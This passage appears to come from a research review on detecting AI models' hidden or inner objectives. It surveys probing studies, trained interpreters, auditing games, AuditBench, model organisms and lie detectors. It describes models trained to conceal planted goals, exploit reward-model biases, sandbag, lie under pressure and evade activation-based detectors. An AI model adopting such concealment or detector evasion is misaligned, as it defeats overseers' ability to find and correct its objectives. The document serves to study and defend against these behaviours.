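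They started with behaviour, using about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse reaches a fork between the cheese and the corner. Three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would get the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps, which is surprising because the mouse has to walk around walls. They concluded that the network pursues more than one goal, depending on the maze.

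About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16×16 numbers, called channels. Mini and colleagues looked at pictures of these channels and found 11 that were highly active wherever the cheese was. To test whether the network uses them, they replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from a different maze. If the channels affect behaviour only through the cheese's position, replacements from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Over 200 mazes, the most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese positions differed and in 11% when they matched. So the channels affect behaviour mostly through the cheese's position, but they also carry something else.

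Setting one of 32,768 activations to a large value often sent the mouse towards the corresponding spot in the maze. The team measured success by the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to the target, which avoids penalising long paths. On 13×13 mazes, this was 0.647 with one edited channel and 0.695 with all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked better, so the network must have other cheese-seeking mechanisms that the team hadn't found. Spots far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to reach.

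To their knowledge, Mini and colleagues were the first to pinpoint a goal representation inside a trained policy network. The representation they found encodes where the cheese is. The claim that the mouse wants to go there rests on their interventions, and these edits don't locate the network's other goal, the corner.

### An agenda for detecting objectives

Paul Colognese and Jose wanted a general procedure that didn't depend on someone spotting the right channels by eye. They define an internal objective as the criterion that an agent's action-selection mechanism uses to choose actions that lead to its target outcome. This is broader than Hubinger and colleagues' definition because the mechanism needn't be a search. Under this definition, a thermostat has an internal objective, which is its stored temperature.

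They argue that a detector could find such a criterion because it must contain information about the target, or it couldn't separate good actions from bad ones. In a complicated environment, some of that information must concern the present situation, such as where the cheese is in this particular maze. An overseer who can see the model's inputs also knows where the cheese is, and can look for activations that track its location. The overseer should therefore look for activations that carry information about a possible target and that the model uses to select actions.

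They tested this with probes on the maze networks. One network had learned to seek cheese, another to go to the top-right corner, and a third had random weights. In the middle and later layers, probes could locate the cheese better in the cheese-seeking network than in the other two. When the maze also contained a red gem, the later layers of the cheese-seeking network carried the position of the cheese but little about the gem. (The gem was harder for probes to find even in the raw image, which weakens the comparison a bit.)

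To turn this into a detector, they let the network take one step in each of 1,500 mazes, trained probes for the cheese and the gem, and reported the object with the higher score as the target. The detector correctly reported the cheese, but they already knew the answer. They acknowledged three limits. The overseer has to list the candidate targets in advance. The score can't distinguish "go to the cheese" from "avoid the cheese", since both require knowing where the cheese is. The method also fails for the top-right corner, because every network they tried represented its location.

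A high score shows that a simple classifier can easily read information about the target from the activations, which is some evidence that the network has extracted it. Colognese and Jose had treated the score as a proxy for how much information about the target the activations contain, but a reader pointed out that no layer can contain more information about the cheese than the original image does. Their agenda still lacks a way to distinguish an objective from other information used in action selection, such as the mouse's position.

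### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for something closer to a search in an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the level unsolvable, and planning ahead helps. The agent's designers had given it no explicit model of how the game responds to moves, and the researchers asked whether it had learned to plan anyway.

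They guessed that such an agent would represent two concepts for each square of the grid. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other is the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. The labels come from recording what the agent does as it plays.

Linear probes read these concepts from the 32 activations for each square. They did far better than probes that saw only the game board, so they weren't just solving the puzzle themselves. The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, tended to form connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before playing, the decoded routes became more accurate, as one would expect if the agent was using the time to improve its plan.

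Bush and colleagues then built levels to test interventions, each with a short route that the agent would normally take and a long route. They added the probe's "never" vector to the activations for squares on the short route, and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. They ran 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals.

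| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vector | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vector | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors redirected the agent in around 30% of cases, with very large variation between vectors, so some of the raw success comes simply from disturbing the network. The advantage over random vectors is still wide for the agent's route, but narrower for the box's route in the first layer.

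Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested the same concepts in an agent with the same architecture, but used hard levels instead of purpose-built ones. Editing the box direction changed the agent's behaviour as intended in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failed edits would have got a box stuck. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a case as a success if any of them worked, the figure rose to 82.5%. Editing the agent's direction worked in only 7.1% of cases, compared with more than 90% in the other study. The two teams used different edits as well as different levels, so it's hard to say which explains the different results. Both studies provide evidence of a box plan, and the network may mostly work out the agent's route from that plan.

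The agent has a plan, but to be a mesa-optimiser it must also search. Bush and colleagues show examples in which the agent appears to draft a route, find it blocked and switch to another. Taufeeque and colleagues also saw changes of plan, but they found no representation of how good each plan is and concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't search. Such a representation would be the most useful thing for a detector of inner objectives to read. The probes predict what the agent will do, sometimes 50 steps ahead, but researchers rely on their own knowledge of the game to explain why the agent does it.

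### Goals in language-model agents

Probes can also decode a goal that isn't the model's own. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained networks to predict the moves of agents that visit coloured locations in a set order. The training data never included the order, but linear probes could decode which location the agent was heading for. The network had learned to represent the agent's goal in order to predict its next move.

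The same network can also act on such goals. The researchers trained a linear edit for each location and switched the edits on in the right order, which was enough to solve longer tasks in orders that hadn't occurred in training. Edits worked best in the middle of the network, although probes could read the goal up to the last layer. The researchers later trained a controller that discovers useful edits without any goal labels, so someone would have to watch the resulting behaviour to find out what each edit does.

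Arghal and colleagues tried probes on a real language model, GPT-OSS-20B, which had to move through a grid to a goal square. The prompt described the grid and the goal in text. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference to the model's performance. But when the grid contained a key, the model picked it up in 17% of runs even though there was no door to open, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games during its original training. A behavioural detector might report this attraction to keys as a small additional goal.

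For each position on the grid, the researchers trained a probe to identify whether the model's activations represented a wall, an open square, the agent, the goal or padding around a smaller grid. A small neural network reached 75.7% accuracy on 11×11 grids, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. It placed the agent and the goal within two steps of their true positions on average, but was imprecise about walls. Another decoder predicted the next move from activations recorded after the model had finished reasoning, with 66.5% accuracy compared with 25% for random guessing. It was much less accurate on whole sequences. From activations recorded before reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% by chance.

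The decoded map can help explain mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the map the probe decoded. Arghal and colleagues take this to mean that many failures come from an imprecise internal map rather than from not pursuing the goal. That seems plausible, but on an open grid two of the four possible moves are often optimal, so some of the errors would be optimal even on an unrelated map.

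Their interventions were less successful. They replaced activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal had moved. This changed the model's choices only when they edited all layers at once, at the tokens describing the grid or just before the answer. Editing one layer at the positions where the probes had read the map had no effect. So the probes found information that the model contains, but the study did not show that the model's behaviour depends on it. The goal was also written in the prompt, so the study examines how a model represents an assigned goal, not whether it has an inner objective of its own.

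### Interpreters that write out a list

A probe can only detect what it was trained to detect. A trained interpreter is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and describes them in words, so nobody has to list the possible goals beforehand. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, built one that returns a bulleted list of instructions.

The main target is Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with about nine billion parameters. PRISM records the activations at one middle layer for the last 128 tokens of a response. A learned projection converts them into 128 artificial "words", which go into a copy of the model with a small set of extra trained weights. The copy then generates the list without receiving the prompt or the response as text.

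Training has two stages. In the first, the interpreter learns from about 280,000 examples to reproduce a list of the instructions in each prompt. In the second, it writes several lists for the same activations and another language model judges them. The reward is

$$r = \text{coverage} - 0.4 \times \text{hallucination} - \text{length penalty}$$

where coverage is the share of true instructions that the list includes, and hallucination is the share of its bullets that nothing supports. If a prompt has four instructions, and the interpreter writes four bullets that capture three of them and invent one, the reward is 0.75 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.65. Missing an instruction costs more than inventing one, because an auditor can at least see an invented bullet and check it. The length penalty discourages lists that are much too long or too short.

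Gressel and colleagues then tested PRISM on 250 prompts of a kind not included in its training. Each gave the model an innocent role, a covert goal and orders to conceal that goal. PRISM recovered 84.4% of the covert instructions, while two earlier activation-based interpreters, retrained for the same model, recovered 43.6% and 36.8%. GPT-5.5 recovered 55.6% from the text of the response alone, more than either of the earlier interpreters.

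To test what the activations add, the team kept the responses fixed but blocked the model from attending to the prompt while they recorded the activations. On the same 250 cases, coverage of all instructions fell from 64.6% to 32.8%. Much of what PRISM reports therefore depends on the model's access to the prompt. This is fine for catching a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, but less promising for detecting an objective that was never in a prompt.

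A related problem is that the labels record what the prompt told the model to do, whether or not the model did it. Qwen refused all 1,500 harmful requests in one set, yet PRISM still recovered 61.5% of the harmful instructions. PRISM correctly reported what the model had been told, but it would be wrong to read those instructions as what the model was pursuing. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and propose new labels that mark which instructions the model followed. To read an inner objective, the interpreter would also have to detect a goal that training had put into the weights.

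### Comparison with a reference model

The last approach doesn't try to read a goal at all. It looks for prompts on which a suspect model computes something that a clean model doesn't. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with the suspect, a public model that they assume to be clean, and roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. They train the clean model to imitate the suspect's activations on those prompts:

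$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{l}\left\lVert h_l^{\text{ref}(\theta)}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right\rVert^2$$

Here $h_l(x)$ is the vector of activations at layer $l$ for the last token of prompt $x$, and $N$ is the number of prompts. The imitation learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but gets no training on any hidden behaviour that none of the prompts trigger. The auditor then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and ranks those prompts by how far the two models' activations differ.

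In the main example, the suspect responds with a quotation from Voldemort when a user expresses obsession with Harry Potter. The test set had 518 groups of prompts. The group about Harry Potter in general scored 6.06 standard deviations above the average, and the group about obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.74, though neither topic triggers the behaviour. The auditor can therefore find topics related to a trigger without guessing the trigger itself. This would have helped Shakhovska and colleagues, whose clean texts never contained their trigger. The researchers don't expect the method to work for triggers that are arbitrary strings of characters, since these have no related topics.

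The method also ranked the relevant prompts well above chance for seven other planted backdoors, a model that deliberately underperforms on tests, and a model trained to cheat on coding tasks. Results were weaker for political censorship in two Chinese models. For DeepSeek-7B, neither of the two relevant groups ranked in the top ten. The coding result deserves less weight than its perfect score suggests, because only one group was relevant and the researchers had placed it close to the trigger.

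Someone who knows about the method could train the suspect model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. Haselhorst and colleagues report that this can't hide the backdoor without weakening it. But in one of their runs, the Harry Potter group dropped from 1st place to 31st while the backdoor still worked on 48% of its triggers. An auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed it, and a backdoor that works about half the time can still do a lot of harm.

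The larger difficulty in detecting inner objectives is that the method assumes the hidden behaviour does not appear on ordinary prompts. The coin agent, however, runs right on every level. A reference network that learned to imitate it on ordinary levels would probably learn to run right too, leaving no difference between the two to detect. The method suits a deceptive model that acts on its goal only in rare circumstances. Even then, it only ranks prompts, and a person has to work out the goal from the ranking. Haselhorst and colleagues also warn against treating a clean result as a safety certificate.

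The four approaches need different access and rest on different assumptions:

| Approach | What it reads | Access needed | What would have to be true for the reading to be the inner objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference from behaviour | Choices across situations | Records of behaviour, and ideally the freedom to design new environments | The true objective is among the candidates, the assumptions about mistakes are right, the tests separate the rivals, and the model's own search serves the inferred reward |
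| Probes with interventions | A chosen concept in the activations | Activations that researchers can read and edit, plus labels for the concept | The concept is the criterion by which the model chooses, and not a belief, a plan or somebody else's goal |
| Trained interpreters | Whatever the interpreter can put into words from the activations | Activations, plus a large set of examples with known instructions | Skill at reading instructions from prompts carries over to goals in the weights, and the list contains only goals that the model pursues |
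| Comparison with a reference model | Differences in activations, prompt by prompt | Activations of the suspect, a clean model to train, and ordinary and test prompts | The objective is dormant on the ordinary prompts and absent from the clean model, some test prompts come close to activating it, and a person can infer it from the ranking |

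## Testing a detector against known answers

Researchers can test a detector by running it on models whose objectives they already know. They don't know the objectives of ordinary models, so they plant an objective in a model, give the model to auditors who don't know the objective, and score the auditors' verdicts.

### Auditing games

In 2022, alignment researchers proposed this kind of test for inner objectives and called it an *auditing game*. A red team builds the models, and a blue team applies its detection method to them. If the blue team succeeds, the red team tries something harder. For example, the red team could train several agents to reach different objects in a maze and ask the blue team which agent is after which object. Or it could train one chess program to capture the king and another to capture the queen, two goals that often lead to the same moves.

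The game also has a judge, who makes sure that the blue team can win only by using its method. Suppose the red team trains one network to play chess well and another to play random legal moves, and asks which is an optimiser. Anybody could tell by watching a game, so a correct answer would not show that the blue team's method for reading a network's internals works.

The proposal still has no solution to one problem. The red team can't score the answers without knowing which models have the property in question, and the blue team is trying to build a reliable way to find that out. Behaviour gives limited evidence. A network that wins at chess is probably optimising something, but one that plays random moves could still be running an unnecessary search internally, so the red team can't be sure it is a negative example. When the property is a model's objective, the red team knows only what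 it rewarded, and the coin agent shows that a model can go on to pursue something quite different.

### A model that games its reward model

Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known game of this kind, published in 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The objective they planted in a chatbot was to exploit biases in reward models, and they wanted the chatbot to keep this hidden. Reward models are networks that companies train to predict how highly people would rate a response. The companies then use those predictions as the reward when they train a chatbot.

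The researchers first trained the chatbot on synthetic documents claiming that reward models have 52 biases, such as giving higher scores to responses that recommend a film or encourage the user to vote. They then fine-tuned it on responses generated under special instructions, and used reinforcement learning to make it exploit the biases and hide its objective. They left five biases out of this later training, so exploiting those five would be evidence that the chatbot was pursuing high scores rather than repeating learned habits.

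Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the procedure on Llama 3.3 70B with a simpler training method, and their model exploited the held-out biases. A version fine-tuned only on high-scoring responses generalised less well, so two attempts to plant the same objective can produce different results. Exploiting the held-out biases is good evidence of something broader than habits, but the training text still described all of the biases. The model might be reproducing behaviour which that text attributed to AI systems, and exploiting a bias doesn't require an internal search. The label is therefore better supported as a description of a behavioural objective than of an inner one.

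Four teams investigated the original model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. One successful technique used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into many features that people can try to interpret. The teams inspected the active features and recognised the subject. But the researchers had trained that autoencoder on the planted documents, an advantage that an auditor of an ordinary model might not have.

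Three of the four teams succeeded, but with so few teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. All four teams also examined the same model, so the result shows even less about how they would do with a different one. The same people can't repeat the test because they now know the answer.

AI agents can play the game any number of times. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent solved it in 13% of runs. When many agents worked in parallel and an outer loop combined their findings, the figure rose to 42%. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so these results may slightly overstate their ability. To win, the agents relied on interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data. Their reliance on the search engine is worrying because the planted objective came from documents that describe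 it in plain English, and there would be no such documents for a goal that a model acquired by accident.

The replication also shows that a technique that works on one model can fail on another that has been trained to conceal its objective. In the original game, making the model write the user's next message revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and having it complete a third-person description of a misbehaving assistant did so in 11.4%. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each technique 100 times on their model after training it to conceal the objective, and both success rates dropped to nearly zero. They found a feature in a standard autoencoder that was active when the model exploited a bias, but it was also active on chemistry terms. They don't know whether it would have helped an auditor who hadn't been told what to look for.

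### AuditBench

A single planted objective can't support general conclusions, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models for *AuditBench* (2026). They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour in one model with 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which demonstrated it, and in another with 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations that had uncovered it. They then made two versions of each resulting model, one trained not to confess with a weaker method and the other with a stronger one.

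The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial language model. It chats with the target, uses any extra tool the researchers supply, and submits ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeds if another language model judges that one of the guesses is correct. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each target with each of 13 tool configurations.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
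|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the target's answer, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated red-teaming tool | 30.9% |
| Editing activations to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

In the three best configurations, a helper model wrote many different prompts so the agent didn't have to. Without the helper, the same three tools did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent often didn't use the tools it had. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it.

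Tools that read or edit activations gave mixed results. On document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They could help much more in individual cases. On one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a trained interpreter that answers questions. But on models with the stronger concealment training, the activation tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average. The agent followed false leads from some tools, and editing targets to be more honest often produced false confessions.

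The training method mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model (trained on documents, with weaker concealment) and 22.2% on the hardest (trained on transcripts, with stronger concealment). On the hardest type, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

These scores overstate how useful the agent would be in a real audit, because it gets full credit for one right guess out of ten, while an auditor with ten hypotheses about a real model has no answer key to show which is correct. The scores can also understate what the agent finds, because it gets no credit for identifying a genuine quirk of the original Llama model. Most of the 14 targets are only behaviours, and AuditBench doesn't test whether a model that flatters people does so to pursue a goal.

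Some of the labels may also be unreliable. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check of 13 AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to relevant prompts, and the lower end of the confidence interval for the difference between its rate and that of unmodified Qwen3-14B had to be above 20 percentage points. Only 7 passed. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that all of their main targets showed the planted behaviour more strongly than the untrained model, but that is a weaker requirement. If a detector finds nothing in a model that rarely does what its label describes, it is hard to tell whether the detector or the label is wrong.

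Other games test whether auditors can tell compromised models from benign ones. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), the blue team gets two models and has to pick the compromised one. With hints from the red team, methods based on adversarial attacks always picked the right image classifier. For language models, effective auditing also required hints about the bad behaviour, which a real auditor wouldn't get. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes a game between two teams at the UK's AI Security Institute to detect *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests. The red team fine-tuned five models, only some of which were sandbagging. The blue team tried ten detection methods but couldn't reliably separate the sandbagging models from the benign ones. Tests of behaviour alone failed because the sandbagging models imitated a weaker model too well.

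### What a score supports

Suppose a detector did far better than any of these and found the planted objective in 60 models out of 60. By the calculation used earlier for labelled models, we could say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is at most about 5%. This bound applies only to models drawn from the same population as the 60. If a team planted every objective by fine-tuning Llama on synthetic documents, the bound covers only objectives planted in Llama that way.

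It also assumes that the 60 cases are independent, but benchmark models are usually related. The 56 AuditBench models share one base model and cover only 14 behaviours, with four versions of each. If a detector tends to catch or miss all four versions together, 56 successes provide little more evidence than 14, and 14 successes without a miss only bound the miss rate at 19%.

False alarms matter at least as much, because misaligned models may be rare. Suppose that 1% of models are misaligned, and that a detector flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest. Among 10,000 models, it would flag 95 of the 100 misaligned ones and 495 of the 9,900 others. The probability that a flagged model is misaligned is therefore

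$$\frac{95}{95 + 495} \approx 16\%$$

In a test where half of the models are guilty, the same detector's positive verdicts would be right 95% of the time. A detector can thus look excellent on a balanced benchmark and still be wrong about five out of six of the models it flags in practice. (The 1% is only an illustration. Nobody knows the true share.)

For 90% of its positive verdicts to be correct, the detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. Demonstrating a rate that low would require testing roughly 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. No auditing game has used anywhere near that many models. Each clean model would also need to be labeled as having no bad objective, and according to the 2022 proposal, that kind of label is the hardest to justify.

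Negative verdicts are more reliable than positive ones. When this detector passes a model, the chance that the model is misaligned falls from 1% to about 0.05%. But this assumes that the detector catches 95% of natural objectives, as it does with planted ones. If it catches only 20% of natural objectives, a negative verdict lowers the chance from 1% to about 0.84%, which is hardly worth the effort of an audit. The value of a negative verdict therefore depends heavily on whether planted objectives resemble natural ones.

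### How realistic are planted objectives?

Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted flaw a *model organism*, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. They usually make one by fine-tuning a finished language model on a narrow set of examples. If the fine-tuning leaves an unusually clear trace, tests on these models will overstate how well detectors work.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this by planting the same quirks in models in different ways. The harmless quirks were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a fixation on submarines in military conversations. The team trained 61 of these model organisms with seven methods, using two base models of about a billion parameters each. They adjusted the training so that organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally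 often, mostly within six percentage points of a reference version. Any large difference in how easily detectors found the quirk should then come from the training method.

The most realistic of the seven methods altered some of the data from the model's original training, in the stage that uses direct preference optimisation, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. A developer whose data contained the quirk by accident would end up with a similar model. Organisms made this way were the hardest or second-hardest to read in essentially every comparison that used activation oracles or steering (adding a vector to a model's activations to bring the quirk out).

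Szablewski and colleagues also trained another 96 models on responses from the original organisms and from models prompted to show the quirk. Oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in models trained on an organism's responses, compared with 41.1% in organisms made directly. The rate fell to 5.6% when the original organism had learned from preference pairs. One possible explanation is that narrow training data is stylistically odd and leaves its own signature, while a model trained on an organism's ordinary responses picks up the quirk without that signature.

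Some common fixes were unreliable. One, recommended by other researchers, was to dilute the planted data with unrelated text to make detection harder. In eight comparisons with oracles, dilution made the quirk substantially harder to find in two, easier in two, and no different in four. The ranking of training methods also often changed with the quirk and the base model. Shuffling the training data made little difference, so the variation isn't just noise. These are tiny models with silly quirks, and I expect the details to change at larger scale. The central finding is still hard to dismiss, because a detector's score changed a great deal while the behaviour stayed the same.

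*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes a different flaw, which is that narrow training can damage a model. Two of the cake organisms each showed their quirk 71% of the time, but one of them repeated itself when asked ordinary questions, while the other answered normally. Wang and colleagues therefore want researchers to check that an organism shows the planted behaviour, keeps its general abilities, and still has reasoning and activations that look like those of the model it came from.

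They re-examined 19 organisms from the *Lottery* collection with the logit lens, a method that translates a network's intermediate activations into words. It revealed more about the quirk in organisms that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and more of their chat quality (0.61). So the less damaged organisms were easier to read, although the organisms that Szablewski and colleagues considered more realistic were often harder. Nineteen organisms are too few to establish why. But different kinds of realism push benchmark scores in different directions, so we can't assume that the scores are too optimistic and lower them all by a fixed amount.

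To make better organisms, Wang and colleagues recommend training on preference pairs and then averaging the organism's weights with those of its base model:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{base}} + q\,W_{\text{organism}}$$

With $q = 1$ the organism is unchanged, and with $q = 0$ the planted behaviour disappears. Values in between weaken the behaviour but make the model more natural. The team used this to build medical organisms with biases that a real system might learn, such as favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. Again, an auditing agent's success at finding these biases varied with the organism's scores on the other checks.

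This approach treats an organism as natural if it resembles its base model. That makes sense for a small bias but is less convincing for a goal that develops over long reinforcement learning, which could greatly change a model's reasoning and activations.

### The labelling problem in lie detection

Researchers have studied these problems most closely in lie detection. Lie detectors are also meant to identify a model's internal state, and their developers need labelled examples too. Smith and colleagues say that confident labels are scarce partly because it is hard to tell a strategy from a reflex. They use the comparison of a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. The dog might be trying to make its owner believe that it needs the toilet, or it might have learned that whining opens doors. One could find out by watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly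 sceptical.

It can also be unclear whether a language model is trying to deceive anyone. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, and it probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. A harder case is a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. That could be a plan to fool the monitor, or just a habit of writing harshly about some people.

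Smith and colleagues raise two further problems. A model told to play a deceptive character may be following instructions in a fiction, and a prompt may change what the model believes, so that it makes a false statement sincerely. Fine-tuning doesn't remove these ambiguities, because researchers must still work out what the fine-tuned model believes and why it acts as it does. Smith and colleagues still think researchers can make progress by varying the circumstances and seeing how the model responds, much as with the dog.

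Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, surveyed seven existing families of model organisms and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. They then trained 13 organisms whose beliefs they could check, starting from two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One of these organisms secretly believes that the user is female. When asked to translate a sentence into French, it reasons that the user is a woman and chooses feminine word endings, but when asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that it should deny knowing and does so. The team also checked that the beliefs carried over to tasks outside the training.

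They tested four detectors on these organisms and on models instructed or pressured to lie by a prompt. Scores are median balanced accuracies, the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.50. On prompted lies, the three detectors that use activations or output probabilities scored between 0.81 and 0.85. On the trained organisms, two of them fell to 0.52 and 0.50, and the third, a probe the team designed, fell to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82.

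That last result is partly an artefact, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. They had selected organisms whose beliefs appear in their reasoning, so a detector that reads the reasoning was bound to do well. More generally, a red team has to detect a hidden belief somehow before it can label a model as holding it, so it can only build labelled organisms whose lies show up in at least one setting.

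Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tried to get models to lie without training them to. They asked a question neutrally to record what the model believed, then asked it again under pressure, for example by threatening a chess-playing model with deletion if it played too well. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings from eight families of models. When GPT-5 reviewed the candidate lies with all the background information, about 25% of the labels changed. In one setting, which tested whether models judge a message differently when they think they wrote it, 46% changed.

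They then fine-tuned models from the Gemma-3 family to recognise their own lies, using half of the lie types for training and half for testing. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the lie types used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, barely better than asking the model. Since the lies came from the models themselves, artificial examples can't fully explain such failures. Bad labels could also contribute, as Hopkins and colleagues say even their best labels are difficult to trust.

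A detector's score can depend heavily on the test set, as a July 2026 competition called Aletheia's Quest showed. Nineteen teams submitted detectors, and there were two validation sets. According to EleutherAI, a research group that entered, one of the organisers' baseline detectors had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the first set but about 0.56 on the second, which is close to guessing. EleutherAI's best detector without access to the models' internals averaged 0.93 across both sets. This detector used a smaller, trusted language model to answer each question and then check the tested model's claims against its own knowledge.

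### From lies to objectives

This fact-checking method doesn't work for objectives. Comparing a suspect model's answers with a trusted model's can reveal that the suspect gave the wrong capital of France, but the trusted model has no independent information about the suspect's objective. EleutherAI makes a similar point about lies that involve judgement calls or omissions instead of checkable facts.

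The poor transfer of lie detectors from prompted to trained lies seems relevant to interpreters such as PRISM, which learned from prompted goals. If lie detectors lose most of their accuracy when a model is trained to lie rather than prompted to, these interpreters could also lose most of their accuracy on trained goals.

Labels are probably even harder to get for objectives than for lies. To identify a lie about a fact, one can ask the model a neutral question and compare the answer with what it says under pressure. No equally neutral question exists for an objective, because a model with something to hide has a reason to answer falsely in any setting. The model might also not know its own objective. Cooney and colleagues think it is likely possible to train a model that has misaligned goals but isn't aware enough of them to report them honestly. Even a perfect lie detector wouldn't flag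 that model, because the model wouldn't be lying.

Researchers can borrow the method of checking model organisms before using them. The five held-out biases in the reward-model game showed that an objective affected behavior nobody had directly trained, roughly as the French translations did for a belief. A red team could require this kind of evidence for every planted objective, along with control models that behave similarly for other reasons. The benchmark would still include only objectives that some existing test can detect, so it would omit the hardest ones to detect.

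## Certificates from consistency and agreement

A certificate that needs no labels would avoid most of the problems with planted objectives, because an auditor could apply it directly to a model that picked up its objective by accident. Labels also require people who can judge the right answer, and judging gets harder as models become more capable than their judges. A developer could also rerun a label-free check on every new model without building another set of model organisms.

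As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a certificate for detectors of inner objectives. Researchers have built label-free checks for related questions, such as whether a probe reads a model's knowledge, whether stated probabilities are wrong, and whether a model is hiding an answer. Most of these checks rely on true answers being consistent with one another, or on accurate detectors mostly agreeing. But false answers can also be consistent, and detectors can agree because they make the same mistake.

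### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, aimed to identify the knowledge stored in a language model, even when its output is false, without using any known correct answers. In their method, contrast-consistent search, they write out a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once with the answer "Yes" ($x^+$) and once with "No" ($x^-$). They then run the model on both texts and record its activations.

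The most obvious difference between the two texts is the last word. To remove it, the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. A linear probe then converts the activations for each text into a number $p$ between 0 and 1, intended as the probability that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise this loss, averaged over all the questions:

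$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\left(p(x^+), p(x^-)\right)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every input achieves that, so the second term penalises low confidence. The second term isn't enough alone either, because it is zero for a probe that outputs 0 for every input.

Burns and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search on ten datasets. Averaged over five models, it answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs after a correction for bias towards one answer. They excluded a sixth model from the average because it had been trained on most of the datasets. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to induce more wrong answers. Most models were robust to this, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell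 from 80.4% to 70.9%. Contrast-consistent search on the same model stayed accurate, scoring 82.1% without the wrong answers in the prompt and 83.8% with them.

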